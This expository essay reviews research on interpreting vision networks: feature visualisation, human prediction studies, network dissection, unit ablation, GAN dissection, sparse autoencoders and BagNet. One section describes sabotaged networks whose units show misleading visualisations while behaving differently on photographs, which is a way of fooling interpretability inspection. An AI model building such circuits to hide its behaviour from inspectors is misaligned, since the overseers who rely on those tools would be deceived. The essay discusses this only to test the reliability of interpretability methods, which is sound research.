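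The school bus also shows how hard it is to rule out memorisation. The classifier learned its category of typical buses from modified copies of about 26 pictures, two per cent of 1,300 photographs. The unit may respond to what these buses have in common or to similarity to one of a few stored buses, and either kind of unit could produce a complete bus.

### What people can predict from the images

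In these experiments, the researchers judged the images by looking at them. A more demanding test is whether the images help people predict how a unit will respond to new photographs. The human studies that follow used the method of the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, which keeps images natural with hand-designed restrictions instead of a trained generator. Their results therefore concern whether people can infer a unit's behaviour from the image that activates it most, but do not measure how well DGN-AM's images help them do so.

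Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied units inside GoogLeNet. They showed each participant reference images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it very little, then asked which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and real photographs in others. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

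Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with different participants, the gap was larger, at 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they were correct 64% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. People familiar with such networks did no better than laypeople, and results did not differ significantly between randomly sampled units and units chosen for their clear images.

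Borowski and colleagues argue that photographs are the right images to test people on, because people want explanations of how networks treat natural images, though this could be said to give photographs an unfair advantage as references. They add that supporters of synthetic images see an advantage in not having to look natural, because the images can then show more exactly what a unit responds to. If the synthetic images were more exact, that did not help the participants.

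However, the two query photographs came from opposite extremes and differed in many ways, so a participant could choose correctly without identifying which part of a photograph activated the unit. For example, if a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, the reference images might lead someone to choose it whether the unit responds to the mower or the grass.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could identify which part of an image activates a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activates the unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. In a photograph of a lawn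 mower, for example, one patch might cover the mower and the other some of the grass.

Participants who saw synthetic reference images were right 67% of the time. Those who saw photographs, or either of two other kinds of reference, were right 66% to 67% of the time. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have given 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

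Grass in a synthetic picnic area is weak evidence that grass raises the "picnic area" score. In this experiment, synthetic images improved judgements of that sort by only about seven percentage points over no images, and photographs did just as well. Output units may be easier to interpret than the hidden units in the study, because their category names are known. Even so, a safer test would be to cover the grass in real photographs of picnic areas and measure the change in the score.

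Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest of the studies, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which covered nine networks and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed their quality checks. Participants again chose between two photographs. With natural references, they were right about 80% of the time for all the networks, and synthetic references helped less in every comparison. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

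For two of the networks, the researchers also made the task slightly harder. They replaced the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, still far above average, and correspondingly less extreme ones from the low end. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. The images seem to show something about a unit's response at its very peak but little about its response just below. That is a problem for any argument about composition, which depends on how the score changes as parts are added or removed.

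### Images that follow a different path through the network

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) explains why the image that maximises a unit's response can be a poor guide to how the unit responds to other images: the location of a function's maximum puts few limits on its other values. The paper supports this with sabotaged networks, a test on an ordinary network and a mathematical proof.

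For the sabotage, they built a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows a doughnut. It takes input from an existing feather unit F, an existing doughnut unit D and a detector E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. With ReLU(z) meaning z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and k a very large number, one can write the circuit as

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

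For a photograph, E = 1, so the first term is 0 and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E = 0, so the second term is 0 and A equals D. The search starts from noise and produces only synthetic images, so it moves towards a doughnut. The detector classified 99.49% of test images correctly. When the researchers added such circuits to the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, but every visualisation showed the wrong category. With another technique, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

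Few people would expect to encounter such a circuit. Geirhos and colleagues present it as proof that a unit's response to photographs and the image that activates it most can be independent of each other, and then ask whether anything similar happens in an unaltered GoogLeNet. They made visualisations for ten randomly chosen categories and compared the activations in each layer with those from real photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, meaning that a visualisation resembled photographs of its own category about as little as photographs of other categories did. It rose only in the last third.

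The researchers conclude that such images do not explain how the network processes photographs. The test gives good reason for caution, but it cannot replace tests of composition. An exact copy of a training photograph should score about 1, because the network would process it as a photograph, even though it contains nothing new. A generator like DGN-AM's might also score well simply because its images look more like photographs, whatever the classifier contributed. Geirhos and colleagues say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be trustworthy.

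The mathematical part considers someone who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and the images that produce them. How well can this person predict the activation f(x) for another image x? A guess halfway between the extremes is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no other way of guessing can guarantee a smaller error. The proof uses two units with the same extremes. At an image halfway between these extremes, one unit is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum, so any prediction for this image is wrong by at least half the range for one of the two.

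In the example of the invented yards, the adding unit scores 3 for a yard with grass, a tree and a house, and 0 for an empty picture. An all-or-nothing unit could score 3 for the full yard and 0 for everything else. Searches for the highest and lowest scores may therefore return the same two pictures for both units. To distinguish the units, one has to test pictures with only some of the parts. For grass and a tree without a house, the adding unit scores 2, because its score rises with each fitting part, while the all-or-nothing unit scores 0.

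### Replies from defenders

Many of the criticised claims come from *Feature Visualization*. It says that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely occur alongside them, a claim that the experiment with covered patches failed to support. The article also says that the method will never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and describes it as one building block to combine with others. Its lead author and colleagues later recommended using synthetic images together with photographs from the dataset. Anyone who holds this more modest view can accept most of the criticism.

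Defenders can also point out that the proof concerns the worst case, so it shows that misleading units are possible but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and say that how often such units occur in practice is an open problem, though they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. The 82% in the first human study suggests that many units in GoogLeNet are not misleading, at least for extreme photographs. Geirhos and colleagues answer that an observer cannot know in advance whether a particular unit is misleading.

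They recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. For example, Nguyen and colleagues searched for a sequence of frames that would activate a category of human action and obtained videos that jumped from frame to frame, which suggested that the network was insensitive to the order of the frames. They then confirmed this by shuffling the frames of a real video, which hardly changed the network's decision. The scene images likewise only suggest that the classifier responds to certain parts, and testing this would require measurements on photographs.

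### Transformers and diffusion models

Some of the disappointing results could be due to the particular method rather than to feature visualisation itself. The 2023 study left out synthetic images for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way of making them. These networks divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Researchers have since proposed several methods for making such images.

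In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi treat an image as a sum of waves and search over the strengths of the waves instead of over pixels. This discourages fine static, but it is a weak prior and includes no trained generator. They applied the procedure to three convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and to one transformer. For "ladybug", all four produced red and black spots. The smallest convolutional network tended to produce several ladybugs in one picture, while the transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. Because all four networks shared the same prior, these differences are probably due to the networks, but they may reflect how well the search works on each design as well as what each network has learned.

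*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs, instead of searching for the highest activation. The photographs either belong to the category or strongly activate the unit. To compare two images, the method sorts each filter's values across positions and computes the mean squared difference. Suppose a filter for beaks gives (9, 0, 0, 0) at four positions in a photograph of one bird. An image full of beaks, with (9, 9, 9, 9), has a difference of 60.75 from the photograph, while an image with one beak in a different place, (0, 0, 0, 9), has a difference of 0.

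This prevents the repeated fragments that spoil many synthetic images, but the sorting also discards the position of each part. Values from later layers, which depend on larger regions of the image, can restore some of this information. Görgün and colleagues report that all the methods they tried, including their own, have difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, and the sorting may be one reason theirs does.

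VITAL is also designed to keep irrelevant background out of its images. If a unit that responds to a bird's beak is active in photographs that all contain grass, a method that copies typical activations would add grass to the image. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit under study, so grass gets little weight if it had no effect on the beak unit. In the researchers' comparisons, which included a user study, VITAL's images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods, for both transformers and convolutional networks.

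Görgün and colleagues avoid trained generators for the same reason that *Feature Visualization* warned about them, but their method has a related difficulty. To draw a picnic area, it would take its statistics from photographs of picnic areas. The result could be an excellent picture of what the classifier responds to, but unlike the DGN-AM images, it would depend on reference photographs of the scene.

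Diffusion models are much stronger priors than the generators of 2016. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) examines the pictures such a model draws from the inside of another network. An earlier technique, Diffusion Lens, takes the numbers from some point inside an image encoder and, without any search, passes them to a diffusion model that normally draws from the encoder's final output. The encoder here was a transformer with 48 blocks. When the numbers came from its main stream of information, the pictures began to resemble the input photograph only around the 30th block. When they came from individual components, many of the pictures looked alike and did not resemble the input. The paper questions whether such pictures are reliable and proposes a modified technique. One possible explanation is that the diffusion model draws a plausible picture even from numbers that contain little usable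 information, as in the invented example with β = 1, where different units lead to the same yard.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* studies the diffusion model itself, so no second network could have supplied the content. The prior can still influence the result through the search's starting image, which the model produced while the researchers steered it with the chosen feature. If the final image shows a tree beside a house, that arrangement may already have been in the starting image. Comparing the two images would show what the search added.

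A diffusion model would probably draw a sharper picnic area than DGN-AM did, but the picture would be weaker evidence of composition, because such models usually learn from very large collections of captioned pictures that are likely to include many picnic areas. The training set of DGN-AM's generator is known and has no category for them.

It would also allow a direct test of where the layout comes from. One could steer it with two scene classifiers of the same design, an ordinary one and one that responds to parts regardless of their positions. If both produced equally well-arranged picnic areas, the arrangement would not be due to the ordinary classifier. If only the ordinary one did, its information about layout would have made the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' shuffled categories come closest to this test, but their training required the classifier to distinguish whole pictures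 from shuffled ones.

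## Detectors for objects in networks trained without object labels

Removing parts of a scene from real photographs and checking how a classifier's score changes can show which parts it relies on. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues did this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), two years before the first DGN-AM images. They used an AlexNet trained on the 205 scene categories of Places.

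Scenes suit this question better than objects do because the parts of a scene are themselves objects with names. A bedroom contains a bed and a lamp, for example, and researchers already had photographs with these objects outlined and named. A network could recognise faces, by contrast, from nameless pieces quite different from the eyes, nose and mouth that people would list. The classifier had received only scene labels, so any lamp detector in it must have come from learning to recognise scenes.

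### Photographs stripped to the essentials

The researchers started with photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. A program divided each photograph into regions and kept deleting the one whose loss reduced the correct category's score least, until the classifier gave a wrong answer. The remaining regions were roughly the minimum the classifier needed to label the photograph correctly.

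They then repeated the procedure on photographs from SUN, a collection in which people had outlined every object by hand. The program now removed whole objects, so the researchers could count which ones remained.

| Scene | Objects that survived, and in what share of the photographs |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | painting 81%, picture 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
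| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The classifier evidently relies on objects that people would also consider typical of these scenes. The low figures are harder to interpret, because an object may contribute to the score and still rarely be kept. If a window and a wall provide much the same evidence for a bedroom, the program can remove either one with little effect on the score as long as the other remains.

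The high figures also don't show that the classifier combines parts. Walls and windows seldom survived, so many of the stripped bedrooms may have contained little besides a bed, and the classifier could have labelled them correctly by detecting the bed alone.

### Finding the region and asking people for a name

To find out whether single units detect such objects, Zhou and colleagues first had to find which region of a photograph a unit depends on. The network's design meant that a unit at the end of the fifth layer could depend on a square of 195 by 195 pixels, which is most of the image. They took the photographs that activated the unit most, out of a set of 200,000, and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a random patch 11 pixels wide in a different place in every copy. Where the patch changed the activation a great deal, the unit depended on the part of the photograph it covered. Averaged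 over photographs, the region that mattered was about 72 pixels wide, roughly a seventh of the possible area.

Paid annotators then looked at the 60 image regions that activated a unit most. They typed a name for what the regions had in common, marked any regions that did not fit it, and classified the name as a colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. To check their attention, they were also required to reject three images that did not activate the unit. A unit's precision is the share of regions that fitted the name. The researchers analysed only units with a precision above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer.

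Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp. Another 115 units detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units may respond to textures or fragments, or may not have been fully trained. They also don't rule out that the classifier uses other information besides objects.

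They also asked why these objects had acquired detectors. The number of units per object correlated moderately (0.54) with how common the object was in SUN, and much more strongly (0.84) with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object. Training on scene labels thus seems to produce detectors mainly for objects that help to tell scenes apart. A common object such as grass may still get few units if it distinguishes few categories.

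Nguyen and colleagues put DGN-AM's synthetic images of units in the scene classifier's fifth layer next to the highlighted photographs, and the images fitted the names that annotators had given the units. This gives the names some support, because photographs and synthetic images have different weaknesses, but they don't report how many units' images matched their names.

Annotators had described one unit as responding to television screens, but its synthetic images from DGN-AM also contained people on television. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to these people as well. However, the generator may have added the people because many of the screens in its training photographs showed them. One could test this by comparing the unit's activation for a blank screen, a screen with a person on it and a person without a screen.

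### Matching units to labelled regions

Annotators are slow, and they only see a unit's strongest responses. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a calculation. They merged several collections of images into one, called Broden, in which people had labelled nearly every pixel, and which covers 1,197 concepts from colours to whole scenes. For each unit they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They then compared the region above the threshold, M, with the region L that carries a given label:

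IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a unit is active on 100 pixels, trees cover 300 pixels, and 80 pixels belong to both regions, the union has 320 pixels and the IoU is 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector when its best IoU, calculated over the whole collection, was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient. In the example, 16 shared pixels would be enough, so a unit could qualify as a tree detector even if 84% of its active region lay outside the trees. They report that comparisons between networks came out the same with other thresholds.

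The calculated names were reasonably good. For interpretable units in the last convolutional layer, annotators accepted 71% of the calculated names, compared with 91% of the names given by other people.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match recognisable concepts any more than other weighted sums of a layer's units do. They treated the 256 numbers at each position as a list r and multiplied it by a random rotation Q, which turned each number into a mixture of all the old ones. The classifier still gives exactly the same answers, because the next layer can compute Qᵀ(Qr) = r and continue as before. But the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Training had evidently concentrated recognisable concepts in single units far more than random mixing would, although the classifier would work equally well if they were spread out.

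The training data also mattered. Networks trained on Places had units for more concepts than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, even though ImageNet provides object labels and Places doesn't. Bau and colleagues explain that a scene contains many objects, so a network that has to recognise scenes benefits from detecting many of them.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

A unit may match trees without influencing the classifier's answer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), using VGG-16, a deeper classifier trained on a version of Places with 365 categories. The labelled regions now came from a segmentation program, which labels every pixel. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

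One of these units detected aeroplanes. The scene categories include "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but many photographs in these categories contain no plane, and no label indicated which ones do. The researchers tested the unit on ImageNet, using only a threshold on its activation to separate airliners and warplanes from all other objects. Its balanced accuracy, which gives planes and other objects equal weight, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

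The researchers removed a unit by forcing its output to zero everywhere, without retraining the network. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for "ski resort" on training photographs. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. On other photographs, the classifier distinguished ski resorts from the remaining categories with a balanced accuracy of 81.4%. Removing the top four units reduced this to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing. Accuracy over all 365 categories hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

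In the reverse experiment, the researchers kept only the top 20 units and removed the other 492. Accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%, but accuracy over all categories fell to 2.1%. Ski resorts were typical. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a category reduced accuracy for that category to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 percentage points compared with the intact network.

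These figures help explain an earlier finding, cited in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that removing units selective for one class reduces overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Removing the ski resort units nearly abolishes recognition of that category, but average accuracy barely falls because there are 365 categories.

Bau and colleagues also found that each scene category depends on its own combination of units, and that the units important to the most categories match human concepts best. One would expect this if the network builds its categories from shared parts.

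But a network that compares a photograph with stored examples could use the same object units. In the invented yards, the stored examples are (1,1,0), grass and a tree, and (1,0,1), grass and a house. For the stored yard with the tree, setting the tree entry to zero lowers the adding unit from 2 to 1 and the nearest-example unit from 3 to 2, so the removal does not distinguish them. For the full yard (1,1,1), which was not in either unit's training data, the same change lowers the adding unit from 3 to 2 but raises the nearest-example unit from 2 to 3, because the picture now equals a stored yard. Distinguishing composition from comparison with examples therefore requires removing units while the classifier processes unfamiliar combinations. Bau and colleagues used ordinary photographs of the 365 scenes, so their results establish that the object units matter, but not how the later layers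 combine them.

### Describing a unit with a logical formula

A single word can misdescribe a unit. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) instead describes each unit with a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It studies the 512 units in the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on the same 365 scenes. The search first scores each concept on its own by its IoU with the unit and keeps the ten best. It then adds another concept to each of these, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a chosen maximum length, usually ten concepts.

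For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. A formula of three concepts raised this to 0.12, and a formula of ten raised it to 0.17: bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court or badminton court, but not football field and not railing. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, and no single concept matched it well.

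An invented example shows why the score rises. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, including 10 of the images' 20 bullring pixels and 30 of their 60 tennis court pixels. "Bullring" alone has an IoU of 10/110, or 0.09. "Bullring OR tennis court" has an IoU of 40/140, or 0.29. Adding a NOT helps when it excludes labelled pixels where the unit is inactive.

Across all units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, a large relative gain that still leaves most of each unit's behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas examined 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated ones.

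The formulas can also predict errors. One unit responded to water or rivers that are not blue, and it contributed strongly to the category "swimming hole". When the researchers coloured the water in a photograph of a swimming hole blue, the classifier labelled it "grotto", and so did several networks of other designs. Another unit, which contributed to "clean room", also responded to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the label to "clean room", though only in the network the researchers had studied.

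Later work found two weaknesses in the method. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, and propose finding separate formulas for several ranges of activation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) adds that a search which keeps only a few formulas at each step may discard the beginning of the best one, and presents a search that always finds it.

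In these titles, "compositional" has a different meaning from "composition" as used here. The sports formula lists alternatives, any one of which activates the unit, rather than parts that make up a whole. A unit that activates only when a tree and a house are both present would need a formula with an AND between the two objects. But the program checks its formulas pixel by pixel, and hardly any pixel belongs to both a tree and a house, so that formula would score close to zero even if it described the unit perfectly. The formulas can show which things have the same effect on a unit, but are badly suited to showing which things must be present together to activate it.

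### Switching objects off and on in a generator

The findings so far concern classifiers, but making an image of a picnic area also requires a generator. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for object units in generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator starts from random numbers and learns from a discriminator, like the one that helped to train DGN-AM's generator. It receives no labels. Each generator in the study had learned to draw a single type of scene, such as kitchens or church exteriors.

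The researchers ran a segmentation program on the generated images and compared the regions it labelled with the activations of units in the generator. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, far above most values found in classifiers. The tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint, so the unit represented more than a single pattern of pixels.

Whether such units cause the objects is a matter for intervention. For a set of units and a kind of object c, Bau and colleagues define the average causal effect as

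δ = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)],

where x_on is the image with the units forced to a high value, x_off is the image with the units forced to zero, s_c is 1 wherever the segmentation program finds the object and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over images and positions.

In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in 10,000 generated church scenes. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left the buildings unchanged. Where a tree had covered part of a church, walls and windows now appeared. The researchers believe the generator had already computed these hidden details, but the later layers may instead have filled the gap with what usually stands there. In either case, the tree could be removed inside the generator without removing the building, which would not be possible if the generator only stored finished pictures.

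In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units per object erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows in generated bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suspect that a generator cannot leave out an object that nearly every training photograph contains. A simpler explanation is that more than 20 units produce such objects. In the dining room generator, for example, 31 of the 512 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables.

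The researchers also switched on 20 units associated with doors in the church generator, setting them to a high value at one position after another. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, style and orientation suited the wall. Doors appeared most readily where there had been a window. In the sky or on a tree, the same change had almost no effect. Evidently the later layers adapt the part to its surroundings and suppress it where it would not have appeared in a training photograph.

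This is good evidence that a generator can place a known part somewhere new, but only within limits. The network had learned from 1.26 million photographs of churches, so putting a door on a different stretch of wall was only a small departure from what it had seen. It did not draw a door in the sky, which would have been a larger one. Unlike these GANs, the generator that drew the picnic areas learned from 1,000 categories at once, and nobody in these studies switched its units on and off. To draw a picnic area from parts, it would have had to combine trees, grass and tables from different kinds of photograph, which is a larger step than moving a door along a wall.

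### Are the units selective enough?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that "detector" is the wrong word for such units. Their team included Nguyen, the lead author of the DGN-AM paper. They recorded the activations of units in an AlexNet for all 721,536 ImageNet training photographs that the network classified correctly, rather than only the 60 that activated each unit most.

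Of the 60 photographs that activated one unit most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies. This precision of 98% made the unit a butterfly detector by the criterion of Zhou and colleagues. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the full set, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At a threshold low enough to include most of the monarchs, more than 99% of the included photographs showed something else.

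They found similar problems in scene classifiers. They took the units that Network Dissection had rated as the best bus detectors in three networks, two of them trained on scenes, and tested them on ImageNet's buses. On average, buses activated the units more than other objects did, but none reached a precision of 75%, and for one unit, none of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed a bus.

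Gale and colleagues also tested feature visualisation by making 100 PPGN images for each of about 3,300 units in the AlexNet and asking people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the participants said yes for 59.3% of the output units, but for only 4.3% of the units in the fifth layer and 3.1% of those in fc6. Participants had to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the images for the other units may still have shared one of these. The results suggest that the clear examples in papers on hidden units are not typical, at least for a network trained on ImageNet.

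The objection depends partly on how errors are counted. Monarchs make up about one in 580 of the photographs. If a threshold lets through 90% of the monarchs and 10% of everything else, 1,117 monarchs pass along with roughly 72,000 other pictures, so over 98% of what passes is wrong. The aeroplane unit of Bau and colleagues would do no better on this measure. Its balanced accuracy of 85.6% means an average error rate of 14.4%, and planes belong to only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If the error rate is the same for pictures with and without planes, and the categories are equally large, about 99% of the pictures above the unit's threshold show no plane. The two research groups could therefore have described the same unit, one as a good detector and the other as a poor one, and both been correct.

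Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is ultimately a question of terminology. But their criticism still applies to the invented yards, which assumed that each entry is exactly 1 when the part is present and 0 when it is not. When a real tree unit activates, a tree is at best more likely to be present, so if a classifier composes scenes, it does so from uncertain evidence about their parts.

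### Parts spread over many units

Defenders of object detection inside networks can blame the practice of testing one unit at a time. The 2017 study predicted that a concept would often correspond to several units together, and in the 2018 study objects in generated scenes tended to depend on more than one unit. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that descriptions of single units cannot reveal a concept distributed over many.

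Combining several units can reduce both kinds of error. Zhou and colleagues found six lamp units, each of which responded to a type of lamp. Any one of them would miss most lamps, but a later layer that responds when any of the six does would miss far fewer. A later layer can also reduce false alarms by requiring several units to respond at once. Suppose three units each respond to 90% of the monarchs and 10% of the other photographs, and that their errors are independent. All three respond together to 73% of the monarchs, or about 905 pictures, and to 0.1% of the others, or about 720. The share of wrong pictures among those selected falls from over 98% with one unit to 44% with three. Real units probably make many of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller.

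The rotation experiment also supports this reply, since the rotated network recognised scenes exactly as before even though it had only a fifth as many matched concepts. The information about parts was still there, but in weighted sums of units instead of single units. However, someone who can choose the weights freely has a good chance of finding a sum that matches trees, whether or not the classifier uses it. Such a sum needs the same test as a single unit, which is to remove it and see whether the network gets worse at recognising scenes with trees.

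A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such sums without a list of concepts to look for. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer, a, as a combination of features:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each dᵢ is a fixed list with one entry per unit, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature in the current image. There are usually many more features than units. A common form of training makes

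‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

as small as possible. The first term keeps the combination close to the real activations, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that each image has only a few active features. The hope is that a photograph of a yard will activate one feature for grass and another for the tree, even if every unit in the layer responds a little to both. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts these features as units in their own right, alongside single neurons and weighted sums of neurons. Researchers can therefore name them, match them to labelled regions and remove them in the same ways.

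The preference for few features can also produce wrong descriptions of how an image is composed. For example, a layer might have two units and three features: grass with the direction (1, 0), tree with (0, 1) and house with (0.71, 0.71). A lawn with a tree on it produces the activations (1, 1). The correct description uses grass and tree with a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. But "house" with a strength of 1.41 gives the same activations for a penalty of only 1.41λ, so the sparse autoencoder would activate "house" for an image without one. It could similarly merge two parts that often occur together into one feature, even though the network represents them separately. The photographs that activate "house" most might all contain houses, so the error would be noticed only if someone also checked the feature's weaker responses, as Gale and colleagues did for the butterflies.

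## Whether networks know the arrangement of parts or only their presence

Even a complete list of the parts in a picture leaves out where they are. If someone cuts up a photograph of a house on grass and rearranges the patches, the new picture still contains bricks, windows and grass. A classifier whose units detect houses and grass might give both pictures the same score.

Early feature visualisations showed scattered pieces of pepper, which suggested that networks know only which parts are present. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network had learned the structure of a whole pepper or only local features such as the shiny green skin, which may be enough to recognise one. They also suggest that the search method may have caused the scattering, because changing each pixel separately makes it easier to add more shiny skin than to form a single pepper. Some researchers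 obtained more coherent objects by concentrating the changes near the centre of the image, or by starting from an average of training photographs instead of noise. But an average of pepper photographs may already have a pepper in the middle, so a coherent result is weak evidence that the classifier knows how the parts are arranged.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

A classifier may not need the whole pepper. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how accurate a network can be without any information about how the parts of an image are arranged. Their network, BagNet, is a modified ResNet-50 that divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into small square patches. It computes 2,048 numbers from each patch, and weighted sums of these numbers give the patch's evidence for each category. The score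 for category c is the average over all N patches:

score_c(x) = (1/N) Σₚ w_c · φ(xₚ),

where xₚ is the patch at position p, φ(xₚ) is its list of 2,048 numbers and w_c is the list of weights for the category. The weights are the same at every position, so moving a patch elsewhere does not change the average. The adding unit in the example of the invented yards ignores position in the same way. BagNet also counts repetitions, so a picture of five separate wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle does.

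With patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the image's area, BagNet's five best guesses included the correct ImageNet category for 87.6% of photographs. With patches 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, as good as AlexNet. Some of the most useful patches did not show the object. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people are often photographed holding their catch.

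ImageNet can therefore be classified quite well without arrangement, but this does not show that ordinary networks ignore it. To compare them with BagNet, Brendel and Bethge covered parts of an image with their average colour. In BagNet, the effects of covering two distant parts A and B simply add up:

s(x) − s(x without A and B) = [s(x) − s(x without A)] + [s(x) − s(x without B)].

If covering a wheel lowers BagNet's "bicycle" score by 2 and covering the saddle lowers it by 1, covering both lowers it by 3. In a network that responds only to complete bicycles, covering the wheel might remove all the evidence, so also covering the saddle would make no difference. VGG-16 behaved much like BagNet for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts.

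However, the effects of covering parts can add up even when the score depends on how the parts are arranged. A classifier could add 1 for grass at the bottom of the picture and subtract 1 for grass at the top. The effects of covering two parts would still add up, but turning the picture upside down would change the score. Testing for this requires moving the parts.

### Textures that keep features but lose their positions

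Shuffling the pieces of an image leaves seams between them, as in the photographs with shuffled quarters, so it changes the local features as well as their positions. Brendel and Bethge used a method that largely avoids this, the texture synthesis algorithm that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge had introduced in 2015. It runs a photograph through a network and records, for every pair of filters i and j in a layer, the sum

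Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p),

where Fᵢ(p) is the activation of filter i at position p. The program then starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the new image has nearly the same sums.

Suppose an image has four positions from top to bottom. In a photograph, a house filter has the activations (0, 1, 0, 0) and a grass filter has (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying activations at each position and adding the products gives 1 for the house filter with itself, 2 for the grass filter with itself and 0 for the two together. An image with grass above the house, where the grass filter has (1, 1, 0, 0) and the house filter has (0, 0, 0, 1), gives the same three sums, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two images. If both filters were active at the same position, the last sum would rise to 1, so the sums also depend on which features occur together in a small area. The algorithm may therefore keep a window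 frame within a brick wall but place the wall in the sky.

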